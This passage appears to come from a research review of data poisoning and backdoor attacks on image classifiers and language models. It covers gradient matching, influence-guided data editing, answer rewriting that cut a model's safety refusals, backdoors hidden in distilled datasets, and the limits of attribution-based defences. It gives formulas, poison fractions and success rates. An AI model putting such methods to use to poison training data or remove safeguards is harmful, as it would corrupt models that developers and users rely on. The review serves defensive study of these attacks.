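Huang and colleagues returned to the two-level problem and approximated the inner part. Their method, MetaPoison, simulates only a couple of training updates and estimates how a change to the poison would affect the attacker's loss after them. They argued that this is enough because earlier work had proved that the estimate's error shrinks exponentially with each extra step, and because numerical errors build up when a calculation traces many steps. To keep the poison from fitting one network too closely,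 they averaged the estimate over many networks at different stages of training. The poison worked on networks trained from scratch, on other architectures and on models trained by Google's Cloud AutoML service.

MetaPoison needs a lot of computing power. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) puts the amount at the equivalent of 8,893 passes through the training data, including training the surrogate networks.

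### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues avoid looking ahead at all. They start from what an unconstrained attacker would do, which is to add the target image to the training data with the wrong label. Training on that image would push the weights along its gradient. An attacker who has to leave every label correct can try to produce the same push with other images. Gradient matching adjusts the pixels of the poisoned images to minimise:

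mismatch = 1 − cos(g_target, g_poison)

Here g_target is the gradient of the loss on the target image with the attacker's label, g_poison is the sum of the gradients of the poisoned images with their correct labels, and cos is cosine similarity. The mismatch is 0 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The method compares only directions because the size of the gradients varies greatly during training. A limit on how much each pixel can change keeps the alterations hard to see.

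Only the sum of the poisoned images' gradients has to match the target gradient, so each image's own gradient can point in a different direction. Suppose the target gradient is (1, 1) and two poisoned images have the gradients (3, 0) and (0, 3). Each has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the target, but their sum, (3, 3), matches its direction perfectly. A tool that scored each image separately would not detect how closely the pair's combined gradient matches the target.

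An attacker can align gradients instead of solving the two-level problem because a small training step lowers the attacker's loss in proportion to the dot product of the target gradient and the training gradient. TracIn uses this dot product to score existing examples, whereas gradient matching alters the examples to make it positive, so that the victim's ordinary training step also moves the model towards the attacker's label.

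Geiping and colleagues prove that the attacker's loss falls at every training step if the steps are small enough relative to the alignment. If the alignment also stays above a fixed positive value, the gradient of the attacker's loss shrinks to zero, so the victim's ordinary training approaches a point where small changes to the weights no longer reduce that loss.

The proof assumes alignment throughout training, but the method creates it at only one setting of the weights, taken from a fully trained network. Researchers therefore have to measure whether it persists. In a ResNet-18, a common image network, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data. On clean data it turned negative after an early phase, which means ordinary training was moving the network away from the attacker's label.

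Gradient matching also requires much less from the attacker. It needs only one trained network, which can be public, and the images that the attacker will alter. The researchers estimate that poisoning ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, would take over 500 days on one graphics processor with MetaPoison, whereas gradient matching took less than four hours.

### Results, transfer and defences

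On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, Geiping and colleagues altered 1% of the training images. Newly trained ResNet-18 networks gave the target the attacker's label 90% of the time, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison and 1.25% for feature collision. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05% of the images altered.

Those figures are for attacks that each target one chosen picture. On ImageNet, 0.05% is more than 500 images, all altered to change how the model labels a single photograph. Gradient matching therefore uses many examples per target, but the altered images look normal and carry correct labels, so a person checking the data would probably approve them.

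Poisoned examples can become less effective when the victim's training differs even slightly from what the attacker assumed. For example, many developers randomly shift, crop and flip images during training. In one CIFAR-10 test, this reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%, but the rate rose to 91% when the attacker accounted for these changes.

The poison also transfers better to some architectures than to others. Geiping and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of 100 fixed cases, on which four earlier attacks averaged less than 3%:

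| Networks used to craft the poison | Success on ResNet-18 | Success on MobileNet-V2 | Success on VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Poison crafted on ResNet-18 worked almost as well on MobileNet-V2, which has a similar design, but rarely on VGG11. Including VGG11 among the networks used for crafting removed most of that gap, so an attacker who can guess the likely architectures does not need to know which one the victim will use. The poison transferred less well when the researchers uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service. Even with larger changes to the pixels, the attacker's label was the model's top prediction in only one of five runs, though it was among the top five in all of them.

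Geiping and colleagues also tested two kinds of defence. Filters that look for outliers in a network's internal features did little better than random guessing, because the poisoned images were spread among the clean ones. Differentially private training, which limits each example's effect on the weights and adds random noise, weakened the attack. But reducing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered the classifier's ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points.

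### Inverted gradients and metagradients

Later image attacks assume the attacker knows more about the training run. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) studies an attacker who sees the model's current weights and makes new poison at every training step. The attacker first works out a harmful gradient, such as one that would make the average update increase the loss, and then searches for images that produce a similar gradient. This search, known as gradient inversion, began as a privacy attack for reconstructing people's data from the gradients they shared.

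An image that produces a given harmful gradient may not exist. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and a network has far more weights, so most possible gradients don't correspond to any image. This made the attack weaker than sending the harmful gradients directly, which is possible in some forms of shared training. It could still reduce an image classifier to random guessing with as little as 1% of the data poisoned. This is a worst case because the attacker can revise the poisoned data at every training step, whereas an outside contributor or a customer of a fine-tuning service has to submit data in advance.

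Metagradient methods, developed in 2025, return to the exact calculation that researchers had considered impractical. A metagradient measures how the trained model's performance changes with a choice made before training, such as the content of the data. Metagradients are usable for large networks if the training routine is designed so that small changes in the data have smooth, predictable effects. On CIFAR-10, poison crafted this way reduced overall accuracy about ten times as effectively as earlier attacks. However, an attacker does not normally choose the victim's training routine, and the calculation would be less reliable for a routine that responds less smoothly.

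Some evidence suggests that images crafted with metagradients also work on models other than the one used to make them. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni describes crafting canaries, examples that an auditor plants in training data to test how much a model reveals about that data. Canaries crafted on a small model with ordinary training remained effective for auditing larger models with differentially private training. Auditing has a different purpose from poisoning, but transfer between models was also an obstacle for MetaPoison.

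### How far poison can move a model

Some target models are out of reach however well the attacker crafts the data. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked when poison can make training settle at a particular set of weights w. Training settles where the gradients balance, so the poison has to cancel the pull of the clean data at w:

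average clean gradient + ε × average poison gradient = 0

Here ε is the amount of poison relative to clean data, so ε = 0.03 means three poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. If one example can influence the model as strongly as the attacker likes, any amount of poison is enough. In the model that averages nine numbers, adding the single value 55 moves the average from 5 to 10. One example can also have unlimited influence on ordinary regression, which fits a line by minimising squared errors.

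Classifiers are different because their usual loss functions limit how hard an example can pull in the direction that matters. For logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier, the limit is about 0.28. The attacker therefore needs:

ε ≥ (w · g_clean) / 0.28

where g_clean is the average gradient of the clean data at the weights w. Below this threshold, no poison can make training settle at w. If w · g_clean is negative, any amount of poison can work. For neural networks, a similar threshold is a minimum that may not be enough.

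The thresholds can be very high. Lu and colleagues chose target weights that seriously reduced the accuracy of five classifiers, and reaching them required between 0.98 and 2.48 times as much poison as clean data, which is more than any outside contributor could supply. Smaller amounts still did some damage. With ε = 0.03, the researchers' own attack lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by 13.7 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for a version of gradient matching adapted to the same aim. They argue that gradient matching is weaker here because it aligns the directions of gradients without controlling their sizes, so it can't guarantee where training will end. A defence that removes outliers reduced the loss of accuracy on a classifier of handwritten digits from 9.6 to 5.6 points.

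These thresholds apply to one exact set of weights, but an attacker usually wants a behaviour that many sets of weights would produce. Some of those sets may be close to the clean model and need little poison, which is consistent with gradient matching's success on ImageNet with only 0.05% of the data poisoned. The thresholds also matter less to a customer who supplies the whole fine-tuning set, because the poison doesn't have to outweigh anyone else's clean data.

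### Why text is harder to alter

The influence formula assumes a small δ, so it is fairly accurate for imperceptible changes to pixels, but text can't be changed by such small amounts.

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient shows which way each embedding should move, but almost no point in that direction corresponds to a token. The attacker has to choose a real token instead, and its embedding may be too far from the original for the formula's prediction to hold. The text must also remain readable. Replacing one word can break a sentence or change its meaning, and ruling out such replacements leaves fewer edits that would change the model as intended.

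### Editing training data with influence functions

Rosser and colleagues tested the same approach on images and text. Their method, Infusion, uses EK-FAC to find training examples that strongly affect a chosen behaviour, then alters them using Koh and Liang's formula. For images, they trained a small network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, altered 100 of them (0.2%) and repeated the last of the ten passes through the data. They ran 2,000 experiments, pairing each of 200 test images with each of the ten labels.

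The probability of the attacker's label rose in every experiment, by 23 percentage points on average. The label went from being the model's top choice in 10% of cases to 37%. The original 10% were the cases where the attacker's label was correct. In the other 1,800 experiments, the alterations changed the model's answer 547 times, or about 30%.

The researchers compared crafting with inserting the test image under the wrong label. Altering 100 images worked much better than inserting one mislabelled copy and in some experiments rivalled inserting 100 copies, though the 100 copies had a larger effect overall. For an attacker limited to 100 examples, crafting therefore made the attack weaker but better disguised. Random changes of the same size did almost nothing, and altering randomly chosen images was much less effective than altering those picked by influence score.

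Infusion's effect shrank when the researchers retrained for longer, including from scratch. One would expect this from Schioppa and colleagues' finding that influence scores are predictive for only a limited number of further training steps. Infusion is therefore less robust than gradient matching, which succeeded against networks trained from scratch. Transfer between two architectures was weak and uneven. Some pairs of true and target labels showed gains of 20 to 50 percentage points on the other architecture, but these figures are the best of three test images for each pair.

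The language experiments were much less successful. In one, a small model learned the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The attack tried to make the model use a different shift from the one requested. In one example, the requested shift was 16 and the attack made a shift of 9 more likely, but the model remained confident in the correct answer. With a 26-letter alphabet, some shifts were more vulnerable than others, in a pattern that matched how such models tend to represent letters as points on a circle. The researchers conclude that Infusion mainly strengthens tendencies the model already has. The attack had only this limited success even though the researchers made it easier by altering the embeddings directly, so the changes did not have to correspond to real text.

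The other experiment used real tokens. Rosser and colleagues trained a model with eight million weights on about two million simple stories, then tried to make it predict one animal where the story called for another. They edited 100 stories, replacing about a tenth of the tokens in each, and repeated the last 1,000 training updates with the edited stories. Across 90 pairs of animals, the chosen animal usually became more likely, and it gained more than animals the attack had not targeted. But it overtook the correct animal at only 0.1% of the relevant positions on average. A reader would probably also notice changes to one token in ten.

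Poisoned documents made without gradients work far better in similar numbers. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 to plant their gibberish backdoor, even in a model with 13 billion weights. Infusion barely changed the predictions of a model more than a thousand times smaller, though the comparison is rough because the attacks targeted different behaviours. Rosser and colleagues themselves see no good evidence that current attacks like Infusion would survive a full pretraining run or the fine-tuning that follows it.

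### Rewriting whole answers

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang et al., 2026) avoids the problem of small edits by using gradients only to choose which examples to change. The method keeps the question in each chosen example and replaces the entire answer. The main behaviour tested was abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

They ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention, using EK-FAC, and took 1,600 (2.5%) from each end of the ranking. They then fine-tuned four open models after deleting the chosen examples, doubling their weight, or replacing their answers with ones that encouraged or discouraged abstention. Deleting or reweighting them gave no reliable advantage over doing the same to random examples, and sometimes moved the model the wrong way. Rewriting had much larger effects. These are the shares of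 unanswerable questions that each model declined after the researchers replaced answers with abstentions:

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-ranked rewritten | Lowest-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Choosing examples by influence added 2 to 16 percentage points over choosing them at random. The models also declined somewhat more questions they should have answered. Rewriting more examples generally strengthened the effect, but deleting or reweighting more did not. Replacing answers with ones that discouraged abstention moved the models in the opposite direction, and again had a larger effect than making the same change to random examples.

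The failure of deletion seems to conflict with Paulo and colleagues' experiments, in which removing the most influential 20% of a narrow dataset of bad advice reduced misalignment. The amount and type of data probably explain much of the difference. Luo and colleagues removed 2.5% of a broad mixture, and the model could still learn the same behavior from many of the remaining examples.

Rewriting examples from either end of the ranking was effective, although the original examples at the two ends should have had opposite effects. Many of the examples selected at both ends involved unanswerable questions, so the ranking seems to have picked out questions relevant to the behaviour, and the new answers determined which way the model moved. On OLMo2-1B, the only model used to compare a wide range of selection methods, EK-FAC had the strongest lasting effect. Most alternatives, including gradient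 similarity without curvature, were much closer to random selection. A probe for unanswerable questions did about as well as EK-FAC when the new answers discouraged abstention but added little when they encouraged it, probably because many of the examples it selected already contained abstentions. The comparison did not include a text classifier for unanswerable questions, so it is unclear whether an attacker would need gradients to find them.

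Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with safety refusals on OLMo2-7B, where choosing examples by influence had a less consistent effect. When they replaced answers with expressions of compliance, the model's safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 0.84 to 0.63 when the examples were chosen at random and to 0.42 when they were the highest-ranked. On another set of harmful requests, the scores were almost equal, at 0.35 and 0.33. On a collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, random examples did slightly more damage than examples from either end of the ranking.

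This kind of attack would suit someone who can change a limited number of answers in an existing dataset, such as a dishonest annotator. A customer has less need for it because they can write every answer from the start, and an outside contributor usually cannot edit other people's examples. The changes are also much easier to spot than altered pixels. Luo and colleagues drew the replacement answers from small pools of stock phrases, and a reviewer would probably notice the repetition across 1,600 examples.

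## Can dataset distillation compress a harmful training signal?

Dataset distillation creates a small set of new examples to stand in for a large dataset, whereas gradient matching alters existing examples. Researchers have hidden backdoors in distilled image datasets, some with only ten images. Text distillation is less advanced. Its main tests cover harmless tasks such as classifying film reviews, and literature searches on neighbouring topics found no distilled poison set for a language model.

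### How dataset distillation works

Dataset distillation keeps the model fixed and shrinks the training data, as in *Dataset Distillation* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2018). It is easily confused with model distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, usually to get a smaller model, and doesn't have to shrink the training data.

Take a network with starting weights θ₀ and a small set S of synthetic images. One training step of size η on S gives new weights:

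θ₁ = θ₀ − η × ∇L(S, θ₀)

The method then adjusts the pixels in S, and η itself, to minimise L(D, θ₁), the loss of the new weights on the full real dataset D. This is the same two-level problem that a poisoner faces, except that the outer goal is good performance on all the real data. The images don't have to look like anything real. Wang and colleagues got much better results by tracing the calculation through several training steps instead of one.

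They tested the method on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. Ten distilled images, one per digit, trained a network to 94% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 99% for the full dataset. That network started from weights the researchers already knew. Accuracy was much lower when the starting weights were random and unknown, as these results for sets of 100 images show:

| Dataset | Full dataset | Distilled, known start | Distilled, random start | Random real images, random start |
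|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 96.6% | 79.5% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 54.0% | 36.8% | 21.3% |

A result for linear regression helps explain the drop. Suppose the model has one weight for each of F features, and A is the table of M synthetic examples. After one step the weights are:

θ₁ = (I − (η/M) AᵀA) θ₀ + a term that doesn't depend on θ₀

The outcome is the same from every starting point only if the bracket is zero. Each example can correct the weights in only one direction, so making the bracket zero takes at least F examples. A small set can work only if the possible starting points have something in common.

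Fine-tuning is a favourable case for distillation because it starts from trained weights. Wang and colleagues adapted a network trained on ImageNet to two new datasets, using a single distilled image per category. The network reached 70.8% accuracy on PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday objects, compared with 75.6% for the full dataset and 19.4% for one random real image per category. On a set of 200 bird species, the figures were 38.8%, 41.2% and 7.1%. But these images were made for one known set of weights, and an attacker using a commercial fine-tuning service doesn't normally know the weights. In three tests on digit-reading networks with unknown weights, distilled images beat random real ones by only 0.5 to 5.6 percentage points.

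### The poisoning experiment in the first paper

Wang and colleagues also used the method for an attack. They distilled images designed to make a well-trained classifier mistake one category for another after a single training step, but classify everything else correctly. They made the images using 2,000 trained networks and tested the images on 200 others, so the attack did not require knowing the target network's exact weights.

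The baseline was the same number of real images with the wrong label, which is what a simple attacker would use. The distilled images caused the intended mistake far more often on CIFAR-10, but some of the simple attacks did about as well on MNIST. Both tests assumed an attacker who controls everything the model sees during one update. *A Comprehensive Study on Dataset Distillation* (2023) later called the conclusion that distillation makes poisoning more effective, along with a separate claim about privacy, "not entirely correct".

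### Matching gradients and trajectories

Later methods use less compute because they optimize for intermediate targets instead of tracing many training steps. One such method, gradient matching, appeared in 2020. It uses the same idea as the gradient-matching poisoning attack, but it matches the gradient of the whole real dataset and repeats the match as the network trains.

Trajectory matching followed in 2022. It first trains networks on the real data and saves their weights along the way. It then starts a network from one of these saved points, trains it for a few steps on the synthetic images, and adjusts the images to reduce:

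distance between (weights after a few synthetic steps) and (weights saved later in real training)

Gradient matching aligns individual training steps, and small errors can build up over a run. Trajectory matching corrects for this by comparing the model parameters reached after several steps.

*Dark Distillation* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) reports accuracy for both methods on CIFAR-10, with 100 synthetic images replacing 50,000 real ones (0.2% as many). Random guessing would score 10%.

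| Network trained on the distilled images | Gradient matching | Trajectory matching |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 42.6% | 51.7% |
| VGG11 | 35.3% | 34.4% |
| AlexNet | 21.5% | 26.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 18.5% | 16.2% |

With only ten images, the accuracy of ConvNet, a small network that researchers commonly use for distillation, fell to 27.8% for gradient matching and 38.8% for trajectory matching. On ResNet-18, both methods lost more than half of their accuracy, and trajectory matching lost its advantage. These results come from fairly short training runs, so they may understate what the methods can do.

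### Who controls the distillation

Most security research on distillation concerns backdoors in image datasets, but papers make different assumptions about the attacker. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the attacker is a company that distils data as a service, and the victim either uploads a dataset for compression or buys one already distilled. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks on Dataset Distillation* (Chung, Chou and colleagues, 2023), the attacker poisons a dataset and then distils it. In Yang and Zhang's scenario, the attacker intercepts a dataset that someone else distilled honestly, alters it without seeing the real data, and passes it on.

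In all three studies, the victim trains only on data the attacker supplies, and distillation optimises the synthetic set as a whole on the assumption that the model will train on nothing else. The studies therefore don't show that a few distilled examples from an outside contributor would keep their effect when mixed into a larger dataset.

### What survives compression

A backdoor planted in the original data often disappears during distillation. Liu and colleagues added a small fixed pattern to some CIFAR-10 images before compressing the dataset to 100 images. With Wang and colleagues' distillation method and AlexNet, the attack success rate was 69%. With ConvNet, or with gradient matching on either network, it was 10% to 13%, about what a clean model would produce by chance. Planting the trigger directly in one of the 100 distilled images did little better, with a success rate of 15%.

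The attack worked far better when Liu and colleagues kept adjusting the trigger throughout distillation. With 100 images, it succeeded more than 95% of the time in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset, network and distillation method, and the lowest rate was 69%. The models' accuracy on clean images hardly changed. With only ten images, the attack still succeeded close to 100% of the time under Wang and colleagues' method, but less than 30% of the time in all eight gradient-matching tests. Those gradient-matching sets had also become much less useful for ordinary training, with an accuracy of about 23% on clean CIFAR-10 images.

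Chung and colleagues offer a theory of why some triggers survive distillation. They split the loss of a backdoored distilled set into three parts: the conflict between learning from clean images and learning from triggered ones, the information lost in compression, and the gap between performance on the training images and on new ones. A larger trigger makes the triggered images more alike, which narrows that gap. In their experiments, a small white square succeeded 66% of the time and one that covered the whole image 100%. The second result is less impressive because the square replaces the picture, so the model only has to learn a label for a blank image. A better test used a faint pattern laid over the picture. A plain white overlay succeeded 76% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 63% on traffic signs, and optimising the pattern according to the theory raised this to 100% and 95%.

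Work in 2026 has focused on making such triggers harder to see. *SNEAKDOOR* (2026) extends the attacks to distribution matching, a form of distillation that imitates a dataset's overall statistics instead of its gradients. *InkDrop* (2026) reports a good balance between stealth, attack success and ordinary accuracy. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), a survey, describes a backdoor attack on distilled graphs, which are datasets of linked items.

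Altering a finished set harms its usefulness more. Yang and Zhang's attack succeeded almost every time in most tests with ConvNet, but on the 100-image CIFAR-10 set made by trajectory matching, clean accuracy fell from 51.7% to 37.8%. On a harder dataset with 100 categories, the attack succeeded only 42% of the time in one test, and clean accuracy fell from 23.3% to 8.4%. The attack was also unreliable when Yang and Zhang prepared it with AlexNet or either of two VGG networks instead of ConvNet. Average success ranged from 18% to 77% with these networks, although they describe the attack as highly effective across architectures.

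### Which defences researchers tested

Liu and colleagues tried nine defences against their adaptive trigger. Two tools that inspect a trained model for signs of a backdoor did not detect one. A third, which tries to remove the backdoor by further training, reduced the models' accuracy to that of random guessing. Two filters that clean up each image before classification usually stopped the attack but also removed much of the useful detail. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, one of them reduced accuracy from about 64% to 26%.

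The most successful defence was STRIP, which blends each incoming image with others and flags it if the model's answer stays unusually constant. It caught at least 89% of triggered images in 14 of 16 settings, while rejecting very few clean ones, but caught none in the other two. An attacker could also make detection less reliable by accepting a lower success rate. Tools that look for poisoned examples in the dataset itself gave mixed results. The best identified every backdoored image in some tests on house numbers but did no better than chance on another dataset.

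Chung and colleagues tested eight defences against their optimised trigger and judged all of them ineffective, because each either left much of the backdoor in place or made the model too inaccurate. However, many of these models were already inaccurate before any defence was applied. In the CIFAR-10 tests of the white-square trigger, clean accuracy started at only 23% to 29%. Nobody would deploy such a classifier, so the tests are weak evidence of how well the defences would protect a useful model.

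Looking through the images may not help much either. A person can easily inspect 100 of them, but distilled images are often abstract, and Yang and Zhang note that a user who can't compare them with the original set may not notice the changes.

### Distilling text

*Technical Report on Text Dataset Distillation* (2025) describes how researchers adapted the image methods to language. Early versions produced embeddings instead of text because embeddings can be changed gradually. A person can't read such a dataset, and a model with different embeddings can't use it. Replacing each embedding with the nearest real token produces strings of unrelated words.

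Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching*, made readable examples with language models of more than a billion weights. Their method alternates between adjusting the embeddings so that their gradient resembles that of the real data and moving them to nearby tokens that make sense in context. It then discards examples that match poorly or have drifted into the wrong category. Readability also improved the results. On one set of film reviews, accuracy was 90.0% with readable text and 80.8% with unrelated words.

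The match holds only near the starting weights. If β limits how fast the gradients can change, δ is the furthest that the weights move during fine-tuning, and ε is the initial mismatch, then:

mismatch during fine-tuning ≤ 2βδ + ε

The factor of 2 appears because the real and synthetic gradients can each drift by up to βδ. The guarantee is therefore useful for short fine-tuning runs but weakens as the model moves further from where it started.

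Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Phi, a language model, on three classification tasks. These are the accuracies with distilled examples and with random real ones:

| Task | 5 real | 5 distilled | 100 real | Up to 100 distilled | 1,000 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 53.6% | 87.0% | 89.7% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Emotions in tweets | 56.5% | 84.2% | 83.4% | 86.4% | 96.3% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 73.7% | 82.6% | 84.3% | 85.2% | 88.4% |

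Distillation had a large advantage with five examples, the smallest size, and a small one with 100. A simpler method, in which a language model wrote five examples without gradient information, gave 73% to 78%, closing part of the gap.

The distilled text also worked on other models, but it lost much of its advantage over well-chosen real data. Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-1.3B reached between 79% and 89% accuracy when trained on 20 examples per task made with Phi. The distilled text beat random real examples in five of six cases, by 0.8 to 3.5 percentage points. In the sixth, random real examples were 1.7 points better. On tweets, Llama did better with real examples chosen to cover the variety of the dataset (88.5%) than with the distilled text (85.8%).

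In these tasks the model outputs a single label, whereas a chatbot writes whole answers. *Transferable text data distillation by trajectory matching* (2025) applies distillation to instruction tuning, which is closer to how companies train chatbots, and reports an improvement of at most 2.7% over selecting real examples.

In *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) returned to embeddings and used much larger models. They made sets of 50, 100 or 200 synthetic sequences for six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion weights, then tested the trained models on knowledge, maths, programming and common sense. Training on 200 sequences raised Qwen3-32B's score on school maths problems from 94.5% to 97.2%, compared with 96.6% for 200 real passages. The differences between synthetic sequences and real text were mostly this small, and real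 text was sometimes better.

That experiment compares equal amounts of synthetic and real data, so it does not show that 200 sequences can replace a large dataset. Zhang and colleagues leave transfer between models to future work. The format of the synthetic data also makes misuse harder, because embeddings can't be submitted to a fine-tuning service that accepts only text.

### Has anyone distilled a poison set for a language model?

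Four literature searches on neighbouring topics found no demonstration of distillation producing a compact poison set for language-model fine-tuning. No search targeted that exact question, so a demonstration may exist. The closest evidence is Wang and colleagues' one-step attack and the later backdoors, all on image classifiers, along with text distillation for harmless purposes.

The text results make it plausible that a few synthetic examples could carry more of a training signal than the same number of random ones. They don't show that this would hold for harmful behaviour in open-ended answers, or after the examples are mixed with other data. The practical gain could also be small. Distillation helped most with about five examples, and Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten unoptimised ones. Backdoors that need about 1,000 examples, like the one Pallakonda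 and colleagues studied, leave more room for improvement, but the text experiments did not involve triggers.

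## When do attribution rankings fail or not carry over to another model?

Attribution rankings fail when most of a training set pushes a model towards the same behaviour, because the examples that remain after removal can still produce it. A ranking computed on one model is also less accurate for another, although it usually still beats random choice.

### Broad assistant behaviours

In a 2026 AI Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee describe trying to remove ordinary chatbot habits by deleting the training examples responsible for them. They started from a version of OLMo 3 7B that had not yet been fine-tuned as an assistant, and trained an adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data OLMo's developers used for that step. They chose seven behaviours that set the new model apart from the original: using bold text, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks,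 leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

They ranked the examples for each behaviour in four ways, using EK-FAC, a probe, a comparison of activations before and after fine-tuning, and a language model that graded each example. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and compared the result with that of removing the same number of random examples.

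Except for refusal, targeted removal rarely beat random removal, especially at 10% removal. Removing the top examples from a probe for ethical frameworks also appeared to beat it, but probably because the retraining run failed to turn the model into an assistant. The retrained model scored like the original model on every other behaviour too.

Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model use the phrase any less. The researchers also stripped the bold markers from the training examples, but the model used bold in as many answers as before.

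The researchers also trained models on only the coding problems, or only the reasoning and science problems. Most of the seven behaviours still appeared, although bold text and validation of feelings were weaker. Refusal did not increase, but it came back when the researchers took the quarter of the examples ranked highest for refusal and added them to the coding data. Refusal therefore depended on a limited set of examples that a ranking could identify, whereas many different parts of the dataset could produce the other behaviours.

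### An existing persona

Rosser and Lee consider two explanations. Fine-tuning might teach each behaviour through weak signals spread across all the data. Or the model might already have an assistant persona, a set of behaviours that occur together, and any fine-tuning that makes it act as an assistant brings out all of them.

The researchers favour the second explanation, partly because OLMo's developers had already put the model through "mid-training" before fine-tuning. This used 100 billion tokens rich in maths, code, instructions and worked reasoning, including some material that the fine-tuning data reuses. The researchers also had the original model continue from "Okay", the first word of a typical reasoning trace. This moved it towards the fine-tuned model on most behaviours and closed the whole gap on some, but did not increase refusals. In another test, both models continued answers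 that had been cut off just before a behaviour appeared. The original model already showed most of the behaviours, but refusal and validating feelings seemed to be new.

Validating feelings doesn't fit this explanation well. If fine-tuning taught the behaviour, removing the right examples should have weakened it, but removing them didn't. The researchers also repeated part of the experiment on a version of OLMo without mid-training. With four times as much fine-tuning, this model showed mostly the same behaviours, and removing data worked only somewhat better. Mid-training therefore can't be the whole explanation, although pretraining text may also contain assistant-like writing.

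The fine-tuned model also gave a usable answer only 49% of the time, compared with 14.5% before fine-tuning and 98% for OLMo's released version. Models that showed less of a behaviour often gave fewer usable answers too, so some apparent changes in behaviour may be changes in general competence. A full-scale training run could give different results.

### Why narrow bad data is different

The same four methods did better on a test with a known source of harm. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 benign conversations. Training on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, while the benign half alone did not. They removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest and retrained the model:

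| Method | Bad examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation comparison | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The judge did best because a reader could recognise the bad advice. EK-FAC barely beat random removal, even though it removed more bad examples than the activation comparison did. The bad examples it left were apparently more potent. In Paulo and colleagues' mixed dataset, by contrast, EK-FAC removed the more potent bad examples, perhaps partly because their method contrasted better answers with worse ones.

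This test favours a ranking because the harm comes from one known source, the researchers are looking for one narrow trait, and the model does not show that trait before fine-tuning. Refusal in the assistant data is also a narrow trait that is absent before fine-tuning, and a fairly distinct set of examples teaches it.

Whether removing the examples a tool selects works probably depends on how many examples can bring out the persona, not on whether the persona already existed. Researchers also use an existing persona to explain emergent misalignment, in which bad advice brings out a harmful persona that the model learned earlier. Suppose any 1,000 assistant-style examples are enough to make a model act as an assistant. Removing a quarter of 25,000 such examples leaves 18,750, far more than necessary, whichever ones a tool chooses. In the financial mixture, only the bad half pushes the model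 towards misalignment, so a tool that finds most of that half removes most of the cause. The weak effect of deleting examples in Luo and colleagues' broad fine-tuning mixture also fits this explanation.

Rankings can fail when bad training data is narrow and looks unlike the behaviour it causes. Kowal and colleagues found Projection Difference less reliable than influence functions on faulty maths answers.

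These failures offer limited protection against poisoning. Rankings work best for behaviours that the clean data does not teach, and an attacker usually wants a behaviour of that kind. Most of the tests involved removing examples, whereas an attacker adds them. A behaviour that persists after its most relevant examples are removed might still become stronger if someone added many more.

### Earlier doubts about influence functions

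Researchers questioned influence functions in neural networks before anyone applied them to large language models. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) cites earlier evidence that the estimates can become fragile in deep networks, and proposes fine-tuning the model and measuring the result directly. Until 2023, the largest models studied with influence functions were image models with 300 million weights. Grosse and colleagues then extended the method to language models more than 100 times as large, so its accuracy at that scale became a practical question.

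In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) largely answered no. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with benign ones. They took a harmful answer from the fine-tuned model and checked whether each method's top-ranked training example was harmful. With 20 benign examples in the mixture, three gradient-based methods succeeded 82% to 95% of the time. With about 230 benign examples, where random choice would succeed about 8% of the time, they succeeded at most 7% of the time on Llama-2 and 21% on Mistral. A simple comparison of the model's activations succeeded at least 96% of the time on both models.

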